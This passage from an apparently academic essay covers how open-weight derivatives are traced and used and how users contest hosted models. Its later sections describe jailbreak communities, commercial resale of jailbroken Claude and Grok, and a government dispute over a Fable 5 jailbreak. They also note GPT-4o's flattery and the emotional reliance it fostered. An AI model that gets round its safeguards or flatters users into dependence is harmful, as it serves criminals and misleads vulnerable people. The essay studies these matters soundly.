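The records are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million Hugging Face models name a base model. The rest include original models and derivatives whose makers did not declare a parent, and there is no way to tell them apart from the metadata. Even when the parent is known, the method used to derive the model may not be. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues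 (2026) found no stated method for more than half of the 317,133 language models they studied. They trained software to infer the method from each model's tags and configuration file, which lists its technical settings. This increased the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning alone became the most common pattern, at 57 per cent. Some of the inferred labels will be wrong, but uploaders' declarations alone clearly leave out most of the steps.

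### Which derivatives people download

Counting models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) counts downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and including at most one download per user per day. For details that the metadata often omits, hired annotators examined 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models accounted for about half of all downloads.

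In this sample, models made by supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of correct output, received 21 per cent of downloads. Models made by continued pretraining, which is further training of the parent on raw text, received 16 per cent. Both are fine-tunes in the broad sense, and together they received 37 per cent. Quantised models received 4 per cent.

That 4 per cent covers the whole period, during which the share rose rapidly. In a separate count by year, Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models received 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2024 and 12.2 per cent in 2025. Over the same period the average size of a downloaded model grew from 1.8 billion weights to 20.8 billion, which gave more users a reason to want a compressed version. Adapters and similar forms of fine-tuning that need little computing power rose from 6.5 to 8.8 per cent. Merges fell from 3.8 per cent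 in 2023 to 1.3 per cent by 2025.

The figures for repeated derivation are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 7 per cent of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation, but its three most common second-round methods alone add up to 16 per cent. The sample also favours popular models, so a fine-tune that a few hundred enthusiasts download will rarely appear in it. Downloads are only a rough measure of use.

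### Tracing ancestry

You can find a model's parent by reading its card if the uploader has named the parent honestly. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that this worked nearly as well as the best of the more complex methods, which predict a parent from a network of links between models. Reading the card doesn't help when it omits the parent or names the wrong one. In 2026, several research groups published methods that use evidence from the model itself.

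Thakur and Khoury test whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their weights. A direct comparison is easy to defeat, because a person who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units without changing what it does. Their method therefore multiplies the matrix that leads into a layer's hidden units by the matrix that leads out of them:

M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the units reorders the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other in the same way, so the changes cancel out in the product. All trained models of this type show a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, so the researchers subtract it and compare what remains. The score is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

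They tried the method on Llama-2-7B, another Meta model. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, an outside group's fine-tune, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven models with the same dimensions but separate origins scored within 0.0004 of zero. In a test on small models, the method also gave scores near zero to distilled models, which are new models trained to imitate an existing model's output. A distilled model inherits none of the original's weights, though it may behave very much like it.

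The method needs the weights of both models, and the two must have the same dimensions. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can also weaken the signal, but in one attack on small networks, pushing the score reliably below the detection threshold made the model 12 per cent worse at its task.

Because the score is the same in both directions, it cannot show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third member of the family as a "witness". On a map with the parent at the origin, suppose one fine-tune is one step east and another is one step north. From the parent, the two fine-tunes lie at right angles, so the cosine between their directions is 0. From the eastern fine-tune, the parent lies to the west and the sibling to the north-west, 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.71. The angle is narrower from the fine-tune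 because moving from it towards either of the other models involves undoing its own training. The method therefore identifies the parent as the model with the wider angle between the other two.

Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but the same pattern appears. The average cosine was 0.023 from the parent's position and 0.553 from the child's. Across 176 models from 16 families, the method identified the right parent 95.3 per cent of the time with a single witness, and 99.4 per cent with every available witness. The score treats uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face as correct, so any false declarations would have affected it.

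The method works only when ρ < λ/2, where ρ is the cosine between the two fine-tunes' changes and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. It can fail if the child has barely changed or if the witness has changed in much the same direction as the child. Li and colleagues also found that the method usually places a merge of two relatives below their common ancestor, but it does not identify the models that were merged.

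These results give another reason not to infer too much from metadata. On the map, the two siblings are about 1.4 steps apart, while each is one step from the parent. Real families seem to have a similar layout. In 13 of the 16, the original had the smallest average distance to the other models. Siblings' weights therefore tend to spread apart even though their labels, in Laufer and colleagues' data, become more alike.

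*Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses patterns in the weights to separate models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, 2026) uses only the probabilities each model assigns to various texts, not the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, and the model's descendants inherit part of that increase. Ogawa compares these increases to reconstruct a whole lineage tree, including which model came from which. Ogawa tested the method on 25 trees, grown from three base models, that were far simpler than the families on Hugging Face.

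A maker may also lie about a model's ancestry to gain credit, for instance by presenting a copy of its grandparent as its parent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a check for whether the difference in weights between the supposed parent and child matches the difference in their knowledge. The check relies on a trusted authority that can obtain both models and records of the parent's training, and no such body routinely examines uploads to Hugging Face. Thakur and Khoury add that a high score shows that two models have a common origin, but is not a legal finding about who owns them or whether anyone broke a rule.

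## What hobbyists, companies and researchers make of open-weight models

Tags and weights can show which parent model a model came from, but not much about what its makers wanted. Usage records, interviews and companies' own accounts are better evidence of the makers' aims. These sources point to several relevant social groups, which often start from the same few parent models but judge the results by different criteria.

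### Role-play and fiction

The fullest public figures on what people do with open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models, with and without public weights, and passes users' requests on to them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Role-play accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and programming for 15 to 20 per cent. Among Chinese open-weight models, role-play was still the largest single use, at about 33 per cent, but programming and technology together made up 39 per cent.

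This is vendor data, and the method is rough. The researchers could not read the conversations. A classifier sorted about 0.25 per cent of them by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and only for users who had agreed to this for a discount. The role-play category includes role-playing games, creative dialogue and anything the classifier tagged as adult. Usage is also counted in tokens, which gives longer text more weight. Programming prompts on OpenRouter are typically three to four times as long as general ones, so role-play's lead over programming would probably be even wider in a count of requests.

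Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data for their study but chose download counts instead, because OpenRouter offers a limited choice of models to a limited set of users. Its data also exclude people and companies that run models on their own hardware. Nobody knows what share of all open-weight use is role-play.

People who use models for role-play treat them as fellow performers. They want a model to stay in character, remember the plot over a long session and not interrupt a tense scene to give advice. Developers who adapt models for role-play fine-tune them on dialogue to keep characters consistent, and some publish versions with refusals removed.

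Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models partly because these models have fewer content restrictions. That is plausible, but their data doesn't show why users chose a model. Many role-players evidently find the more restricted models good enough, since models without public weights still handled 42 per cent of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70 per cent in May.

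### People who make image styles

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who build and publish image models, mostly as a hobby. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, among them a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers and interface designers. The other two built models for paying clients. The participants published on Hugging Face, on Civitai (a site mainly for image models) and in groups on the chat service Discord, many of them private. In interviews lasting 75 to 90 minutes, they described how they worked, commented on a safety guideline modelled on Civitai's and played the role of a platform's policymaker.

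These creators see a model as a style or subject they have made, such as anime characters, Afro hair textures or 1980s fashion. When one of them asked Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model, for a hanbok, the traditional Korean costume, it produced a Japanese kimono or something unrelated. He collected pictures of hanbok, labelled them by hand and fine-tuned the model on them. By his test the original model was broken, though it drew Western subjects well. Creators don't all use the same test. Some judged originality by how sharp the images were, others by whether a model could draw something no other model could.

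Kang and colleagues found that creators look to platforms for fewer harmful models, recognition for originality, and legal ownership of what they make. All 19 creators accepted that some models, such as those that produce sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people, cause further harm once they are public. Twelve wanted platforms to act decisively against models capable of serious harm. Seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they could not vouch for the parent models they used or control what users did later. Nine worried that other creators would draw attention away from their work, for instance by releasing close imitations. Several hoped to earn money each time someone generated an image, much as YouTubers earn from views.

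The researchers used the first nine interviews and earlier research to make a diagram that named misuse, originality and ownership, and they showed it to the last ten participants. The three things participants said they wanted therefore partly reflect the researchers' categories. The complaints about particular incidents are stronger evidence because participants raised those incidents themselves.

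Some of the creators' complaints were about others repurposing their models, even though they had built those models by repurposing someone else's, often with artwork scraped from the web without a confirmed licence. Many regarded their own models as original because they blended so many sources. One creator found people using his model to make pornography, which he had never wanted. Participants described their models as "out of control" after release. Hobbyists who publish derivatives also have intentions for them, but they have even less power than large developers to make users respect those intentions.

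Communities seem to influence these creators more than official rules do. Seventeen of the 19 relied on a community for help, and 14 of those used mainly Discord, where members test each other's unfinished models. The groups' rules mostly protect members from one another. Someone who copies another member's model may be thrown out, but one participant reported that his community did not strictly enforce bans on harmful models unless they harmed a member. This supports Winner's worry about people without a voice, since a stranger whose face appears in an image is not a member of the community.

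Creators also found their own uses for tools meant to make models more transparent. The researchers showed them a form for disclosing a model's sources and a mark that would link an image to the model behind it. Several saw the mark as a logo to attract followers, or the form as a way to make clear that users were to blame for misuse. The study covers only American makers of image models, and Kang and colleagues suggest that makers of text models may care less about originality.

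### Running a model at home

Home users think of a model as software they possess, like a word processor that works offline. They first check whether it runs on their computer. They mostly want it in a different format and size, usually a quantised version, and are often content to leave its behaviour unchanged.

Open-weight models clearly have many hobbyist users. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, 16.4 per cent of downloads went to a single account, lmstudio-community, which republishes other people's models for a desktop program called LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6 per cent. Download counts don't show whether people want privacy, independence or just a free chatbot, but some users have explained their reasons. Meta asked for personal details from anyone who wanted to download Llama 3 8B. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open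 Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes people on the model's discussion page who had declined to give Meta their contact information and wondered whether this was why they had been refused access.

Choksi and colleagues studied whether open-weight models gather lasting communities, as open-source programs do. They collected the comments and proposed changes on 1.12 million Hugging Face models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any. Activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average and involved about two people. Larger followings tended to decline more steeply. Choksi and colleagues conclude that people on the site increasingly consume finished artefacts rather than create them together.

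They trace this to how weights differ from source code. An outsider who finds a bug in an open-source program can read the code, fix the bug and send the fix to the maintainers. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way, and a developer with spare computing power has more reason to train a new model than to repair an old one. So outsiders mostly contribute improvements to the documentation.

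Choksi and colleagues studied MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Many of the comments on MLX models come from people who tried to run one at home and hit a technical problem. These users gather around each new release, then leave it for the next. The researchers call such communities nomadic and found similar patterns among people interested in role-play, art and finance. These communities still fit Pinch and Bijker's definition of a relevant social group, because their members attach a shared meaning to the models even though they don't stay with any one of them.

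The finding about consumption needs two qualifications. Comments on Hugging Face don't include discussions on Discord, where the creators studied by Kang and colleagues did most of their talking. The count also leaves out people who publish a derivative instead of proposing a change to the parent model, which may be the most common kind of contribution. Even so, the help that creators described was mostly feedback on one person's model rather than joint maintenance. Geneformer, a model that analyses gene activity, is an exception. Outsiders have contributed substantial technical changes to it, and its maintainer answered researchers who asked for the original data and code.

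### Companies that build on Chinese weights

Companies that put a model into a product usually treat it as a component. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

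According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not show this use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the chairmen as calling their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The chairmen said Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository.

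Companies judge a model by whether it does a particular job well enough for the money. According to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens in July cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that runs the weights itself pays for computers instead, so these prices are only a guide to what it saves. In *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, Constantin (2026) reported that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had fallen from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June, meaning it spent about $1.50 to deliver each dollar of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

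One product can use several models. The Information reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen for its customer service agent, which also used OpenAI's newest models. DoorDash's chief technology officer described giving "lower-level work" to Kimi. Some companies also want control. In Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, the head of a marketing firm that sells consumer brands in Asia complained that an American supplier would have taken part of every efficiency gain. His firm downloaded Qwen and Kimi and fine-tuned them on 15 years of its own e-commerce data.

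Customers may not know which model a product is built on, and they have little reason to ask if they like the results. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

The chairmen interpret the same weights very differently. They think a company that adopts a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". Like the opponents of the high-wheeler, they are a relevant social group even if they don't use the machine. They accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but the weights still contain whatever the developer trained into them. Bot Mutiny mentions research, cited in the report, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on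 politically sensitive subjects. A company that tests only the quality of its support summaries would not find such a fault.

The chairmen are less convincing when they compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although it estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

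### Other languages

Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives shift overwhelmingly towards English. Some groups instead adapt models to their own languages, and they consider a released model unfinished until it handles their language competently.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes how researchers continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a large body of Spanish text, and Llama-2 on a large collection of Chinese instructions. Others added Chinese characters to models' vocabularies. A model that has no token for a character must represent it with several smaller pieces, which makes the text longer and means it takes more computation to process.

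Continued pretraining changes most or all of a model's weights. It takes far more data and computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, such as teaching a model a new tone, which may be why it is less common. Research teams did it in these cases, and speakers of a language with no such team may have to wait for one. An image creator can do something similar on a smaller scale, as the maker of the hanbok model did.

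### Researchers who open models up

Researchers study the model itself. They need to examine its parts, change one thing at a time and let others repeat the experiment. For them, finding a flaw can be a successful result. One group designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80 per cent of the time. This would alarm a company, but the researchers could publish it.

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined which kinds of research need a model's weights. They chose eight families of open-weight models and, for each, read up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. Of the roughly 550 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights, and many of those did more than one thing with it.

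| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compression, including quantisation | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining models or their parts | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

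An eighth use, prompting a model and studying its answers, works equally well without the weights. In 137 papers that used hosted-only models, researchers did almost nothing else. Eight of those papers did fine-tune a hosted model, but Miller and colleagues had to search for them specifically. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted files of up to 512 MB and reported a few measures of progress, but didn't show what had changed inside the model. Hosted models also make replication harder, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a version the provider has withdrawn.

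The percentages describe only research that needs weights, since Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model. The sample also favours well-cited work, most of it in computer science. Part of the need for weights comes from business policy. Miller and colleagues point out that companies could give researchers much deeper access to hosted models but limit it to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Deeper access would help someone who studies a model's internals, but not someone who wants to know whether the model runs on a particular phone.

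### One parent and three tests

Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights. Teams have adapted it for different purposes, so its derivatives cannot all be judged by the same standard. Miller and colleagues describe three. One team continued pretraining the model on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. Another compressed it, along with other models, to run on two Xiaomi phones. A third, in Singapore, found the layers that matter most for safety and edited them to help the model resist jailbreaks.

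Suppose someone asks each version how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The medical model works if it gives the correct amount and mentions what might change it, such as the patient's weight. The phone model works if it gives a reasonable answer quickly and without an internet connection. Even the smallest Llama-2 is 14 GB before compression, so the phone model's developers may accept some loss of accuracy to make it fit. The hardened model works if it helps a worried parent but refuses a poisoner who has disguised the request.

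The medical and hardened models conflict most directly, because a parent and a poisoner can ask the same question. A model will sometimes fail the safety team's test if it gives doses readily and a doctor's test if it hesitates. The Singapore team reported that its version still performed well on harmless prompts, so the conflict probably concerns only borderline questions, though these are common in medicine. Compression creates another conflict because rounding the weights could make the medical model lose some of the rarer facts its makers had worked to add.

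Someone could try to merge the medical and hardened versions if both started from the same size of Llama-2. An equal merge would keep half of each set of changes and might satisfy neither group. The groups have little reason to try it, since each can keep its own version.

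## How users of hosted models contest the intended behaviour

The teams that adapted Llama-2 could disagree indefinitely because each had its own copy of the weights. Users of a hosted model have no copy, but if they dislike how it behaves, they can reword their prompts, change the settings the provider offers, share personas (written descriptions of a character for the model to play) or complain in public. In Eglash's terms, they can reinterpret and adapt the model but can't reinvent it unless the provider offers fine-tuning. The provider can also undo their work by updating or withdrawing the model.

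### The first jailbreakers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. In December and January, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They approached the most active posters first and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included a game designer, several academics, a penetration tester (someone hired to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to be interviewed.

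The activity was too new to have a settled name, and participants called it prompt engineering, hacking, alchemy or spellcasting. One explained that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want but its creators don't. Red teaming is a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses on your own side. Inie and colleagues adopted the term because the participants probed limits, worked by hand, built on each other's results and said they meant no harm.

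Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Some enjoyed the attention, and one reached about 100,000 people with a pop song that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Another hoped to be hired. Protest was also a motive, and one participant wanted to show that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his models under control. Several doubted that the offensive text in news reports was the real danger, and participants more often mentioned misinformation and automated hacking as dangers.

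Inie and colleagues' finding that jailbreakers mean no harm applies only to part of the culture. They acknowledge that few people would confess a crime to a researcher. They also recruited people who published their results, and their definition of red teaming leaves out anyone who keeps a jailbreak secret in order to use it.

More recent reports describe people who jailbreak for profit. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. Security researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, another company's model. Kriminal.ai advertised five price levels on the open web and appeared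 in Google search results.

### Ordinary users and organised communities

Most people who try to get past a refusal probably don't think of themselves as jailbreakers. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. A little over a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Many of the rest had never met a refusal. Of those who had, about two-thirds had tried to get past it.

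Fun, testing the chatbot's limits, and wanting particular information were about equally common motives. Women made up 42 per cent of the sample but only 26 per cent of those who had tried. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

Grosse and Ebert asked only about attempts, and their question would also cover a user who just rephrased something. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often describe this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". Some of these users may not have been contesting the intended behaviour. Developers don't want their models to refuse harmless requests, so a user who gets past a mistaken refusal gets the answer the developer would have wanted.

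More committed users gather in groups. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study thought the whole scene was about a dozen active people on Twitter. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a later count of 131 jailbreak communities on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms. In the data for *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9 per cent of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, where people can respond immediately and moderation is light.

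These groups have their own ways of judging whether a jailbreak works. From early 2023 until 2024, the website JailbreakChat published visitors' prompts after a brief check. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that members voted for prompts that worked and against prompts that failed. Members could change their votes at any time, so a popular prompt could fall in the list once a provider blocked it.

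Public credit still matters to some jailbreakers. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which draws on research into coercive control, names the creator of the jailbreak it analyses because he openly takes credit for it and calls his work research. The paper argues that publishing an analysis should help defenders more than attackers, because jailbreaks already circulate freely in jailbreaking communities but are little studied elsewhere.

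*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It warns that if amateurs have reached their limit, academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex attacks, and publishing one could spread it quickly. The paper also found that chatbots' toxic output had fallen over time, and concluded that defences were improving faster than attacks. But toxic language is only one kind of harm, and simple prompts can still work. A criminal who resells access to a jailbroken model needs only a prompt that the provider hasn't blocked yet.

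### How providers respond

Providers most often respond to jailbreaks by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the change reaches every user. Inie and colleagues therefore describe jailbreaks as fragile, since a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow. But replacing one can be quick, as most of their participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt.

Providers also learn from the people they are trying to stop. In the early months, developers urgently needed staff who could find jailbreaks, and a few enthusiasts' collections became a resource for them. Professional red teamers built their first tools from what people were posting on Twitter, and by early 2023 they had an invitation-only chat group for people from different employers. Jailbreakers could turn their hobby into a job, much as some drivers who modified their own cars went on to sell accessories,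 but the jailbreakers' buyer was often the company whose model they had been altering.

Competitions and bounties are another way to get jailbreakers to help developers. HackAPrompt, a global competition, produced a large collection of jailbreaks, nearly all of them aimed at making a model print a set phrase. Inie and colleagues question whether a goal chosen by the organisers changes what people try. A bounty pays outsiders to report faults privately, but a private report brings nothing if nobody answers it, while a public post brings immediate recognition. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a security researcher's complaint that the company does not reply to emails about its models' flaws. This is one person's account and is weak evidence of how Anthropic handles reports in general.

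Platforms that host these communities can also act against them. In December 2025, Reddit banned its main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the ban notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference, and that one user said members had no warning. The ban removed a meeting place and its archive, but Reddit could not stop the members from meeting elsewhere.

### The Fable 5 standoff

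On 12 June 2026, in a dispute over one jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop responding, still had access at 9:01 pm Eastern time that day and lost it at 9:59 pm.

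The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the significance of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that, according to the presidential adviser David Sacks, the government warned Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials feared that Fable's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work, which its safeguards had blocked out of caution. It said several other models could do the same work, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

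Anthropic asked whether the jailbreak gave anyone a new ability, while the government asked whether the safeguards held, so the same jailbreak could be trivial by one test and serious by the other.

The government's test prevailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique, which Amazon researchers had found. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The settlement therefore made the model less useful to programmers who had never tried to jailbreak anything.

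### GPT-4o and the people who wanted to keep it

Users who liked how GPT-4o behaved started the campaign to keep it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives the dates of the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes ChatGPT's default model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update that made the model too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default and GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT, but OpenAI soon restores it |
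| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that the system may switch models during sensitive conversations |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes the version called chatgpt-4o-latest from its programming interface |

GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, which gave people time to build habits around it. During the demonstration that introduced GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users disliked this and protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

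In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user, about a companion the user felt could exist only in that model. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, a Japanese user reported crying all morning.

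Within 24 hours, OpenAI gave way and reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Lai says only that the reversal came within days. The model came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into a campaign. The language of rights appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice, against 14.9 per cent of other posts. It appeared in 51.6 per cent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief showed no clear increase. Only 31 posts contained such strong words, and the full sample of 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, so these numbers are suggestive at best. They are consistent, though, with complaints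 Lai quotes from several users, who objected to OpenAI choosing for them, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

Even after users got GPT-4o back, they could not fully control when it answered them. From September, a person who selected it could still receive answers from another model when the conversation turned emotional. OpenAI had safety reasons for wanting a change. It said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

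OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT the following February, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates demand. If it counts all ChatGPT users, most of them may not have been able to select GPT-4o, and 0.1 per cent of them is still a lot of people.

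### What the campaigners wanted

Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the campaign's hashtag, written between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37 per cent of these, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31 per cent, users' rights in 29 per cent, and the lack of an equal replacement in 28 per cent. A post could count under two of these headings.

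*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest can be seen as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. Grief clearly played a part, but Wu's figures show that it does not fully explain the protest. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, 42 per cent for access to GPT-4o, and only about 1 per cent for compensation or some other specific remedy.

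GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into these categories. So far Wu has checked the categories for reasons but not those for demands. The check used a sample of 200 posts, five models and one human reader, and found moderate to good agreement. People who post under #keep4o are also GPT-4o's most committed defenders, averaging nearly ten posts per account.

It is harder to decide how much weight the campaigners' wishes should carry. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. On this view, the campaign partly resulted from the fault OpenAI wanted to fix. The campaigners could answer that OpenAI had built, sold and praised the model's warmth, and that some of them said the model had helped them through anxiety or depression. Neither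 Wu nor Lai measured whether users were better or worse off with GPT-4o, and public posts can show what people valued but not whether it was good for them.

### Trying to recreate its manner

OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's weights, so nobody outside the company could keep a copy, and outside developers could fine-tune it only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI itself made the most visible attempt to carry GPT-4o's manner over to other models. It said that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let users ask for a warmer tone but not for GPT-4o's other habits. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 also left ChatGPT, on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

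Some versions of GPT-4o remained available through the API, so people with the necessary skill or software could still talk to one. But the most recent fixed version dates from November 2024, and OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT since then. OpenAI removed the closest equivalent to the ChatGPT model, chatgpt-4o-latest, four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who moved to the API could therefore find an older GPT-4o than the one they were used to.

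Users of other companion services have tried to take their companions elsewhere. When the Soulmate app shut down, some people tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, according to earlier research that Lai discusses. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who use the role-play service Character.AI, includes a category for posts about moving to other platforms and about community-made tools that help with the move.

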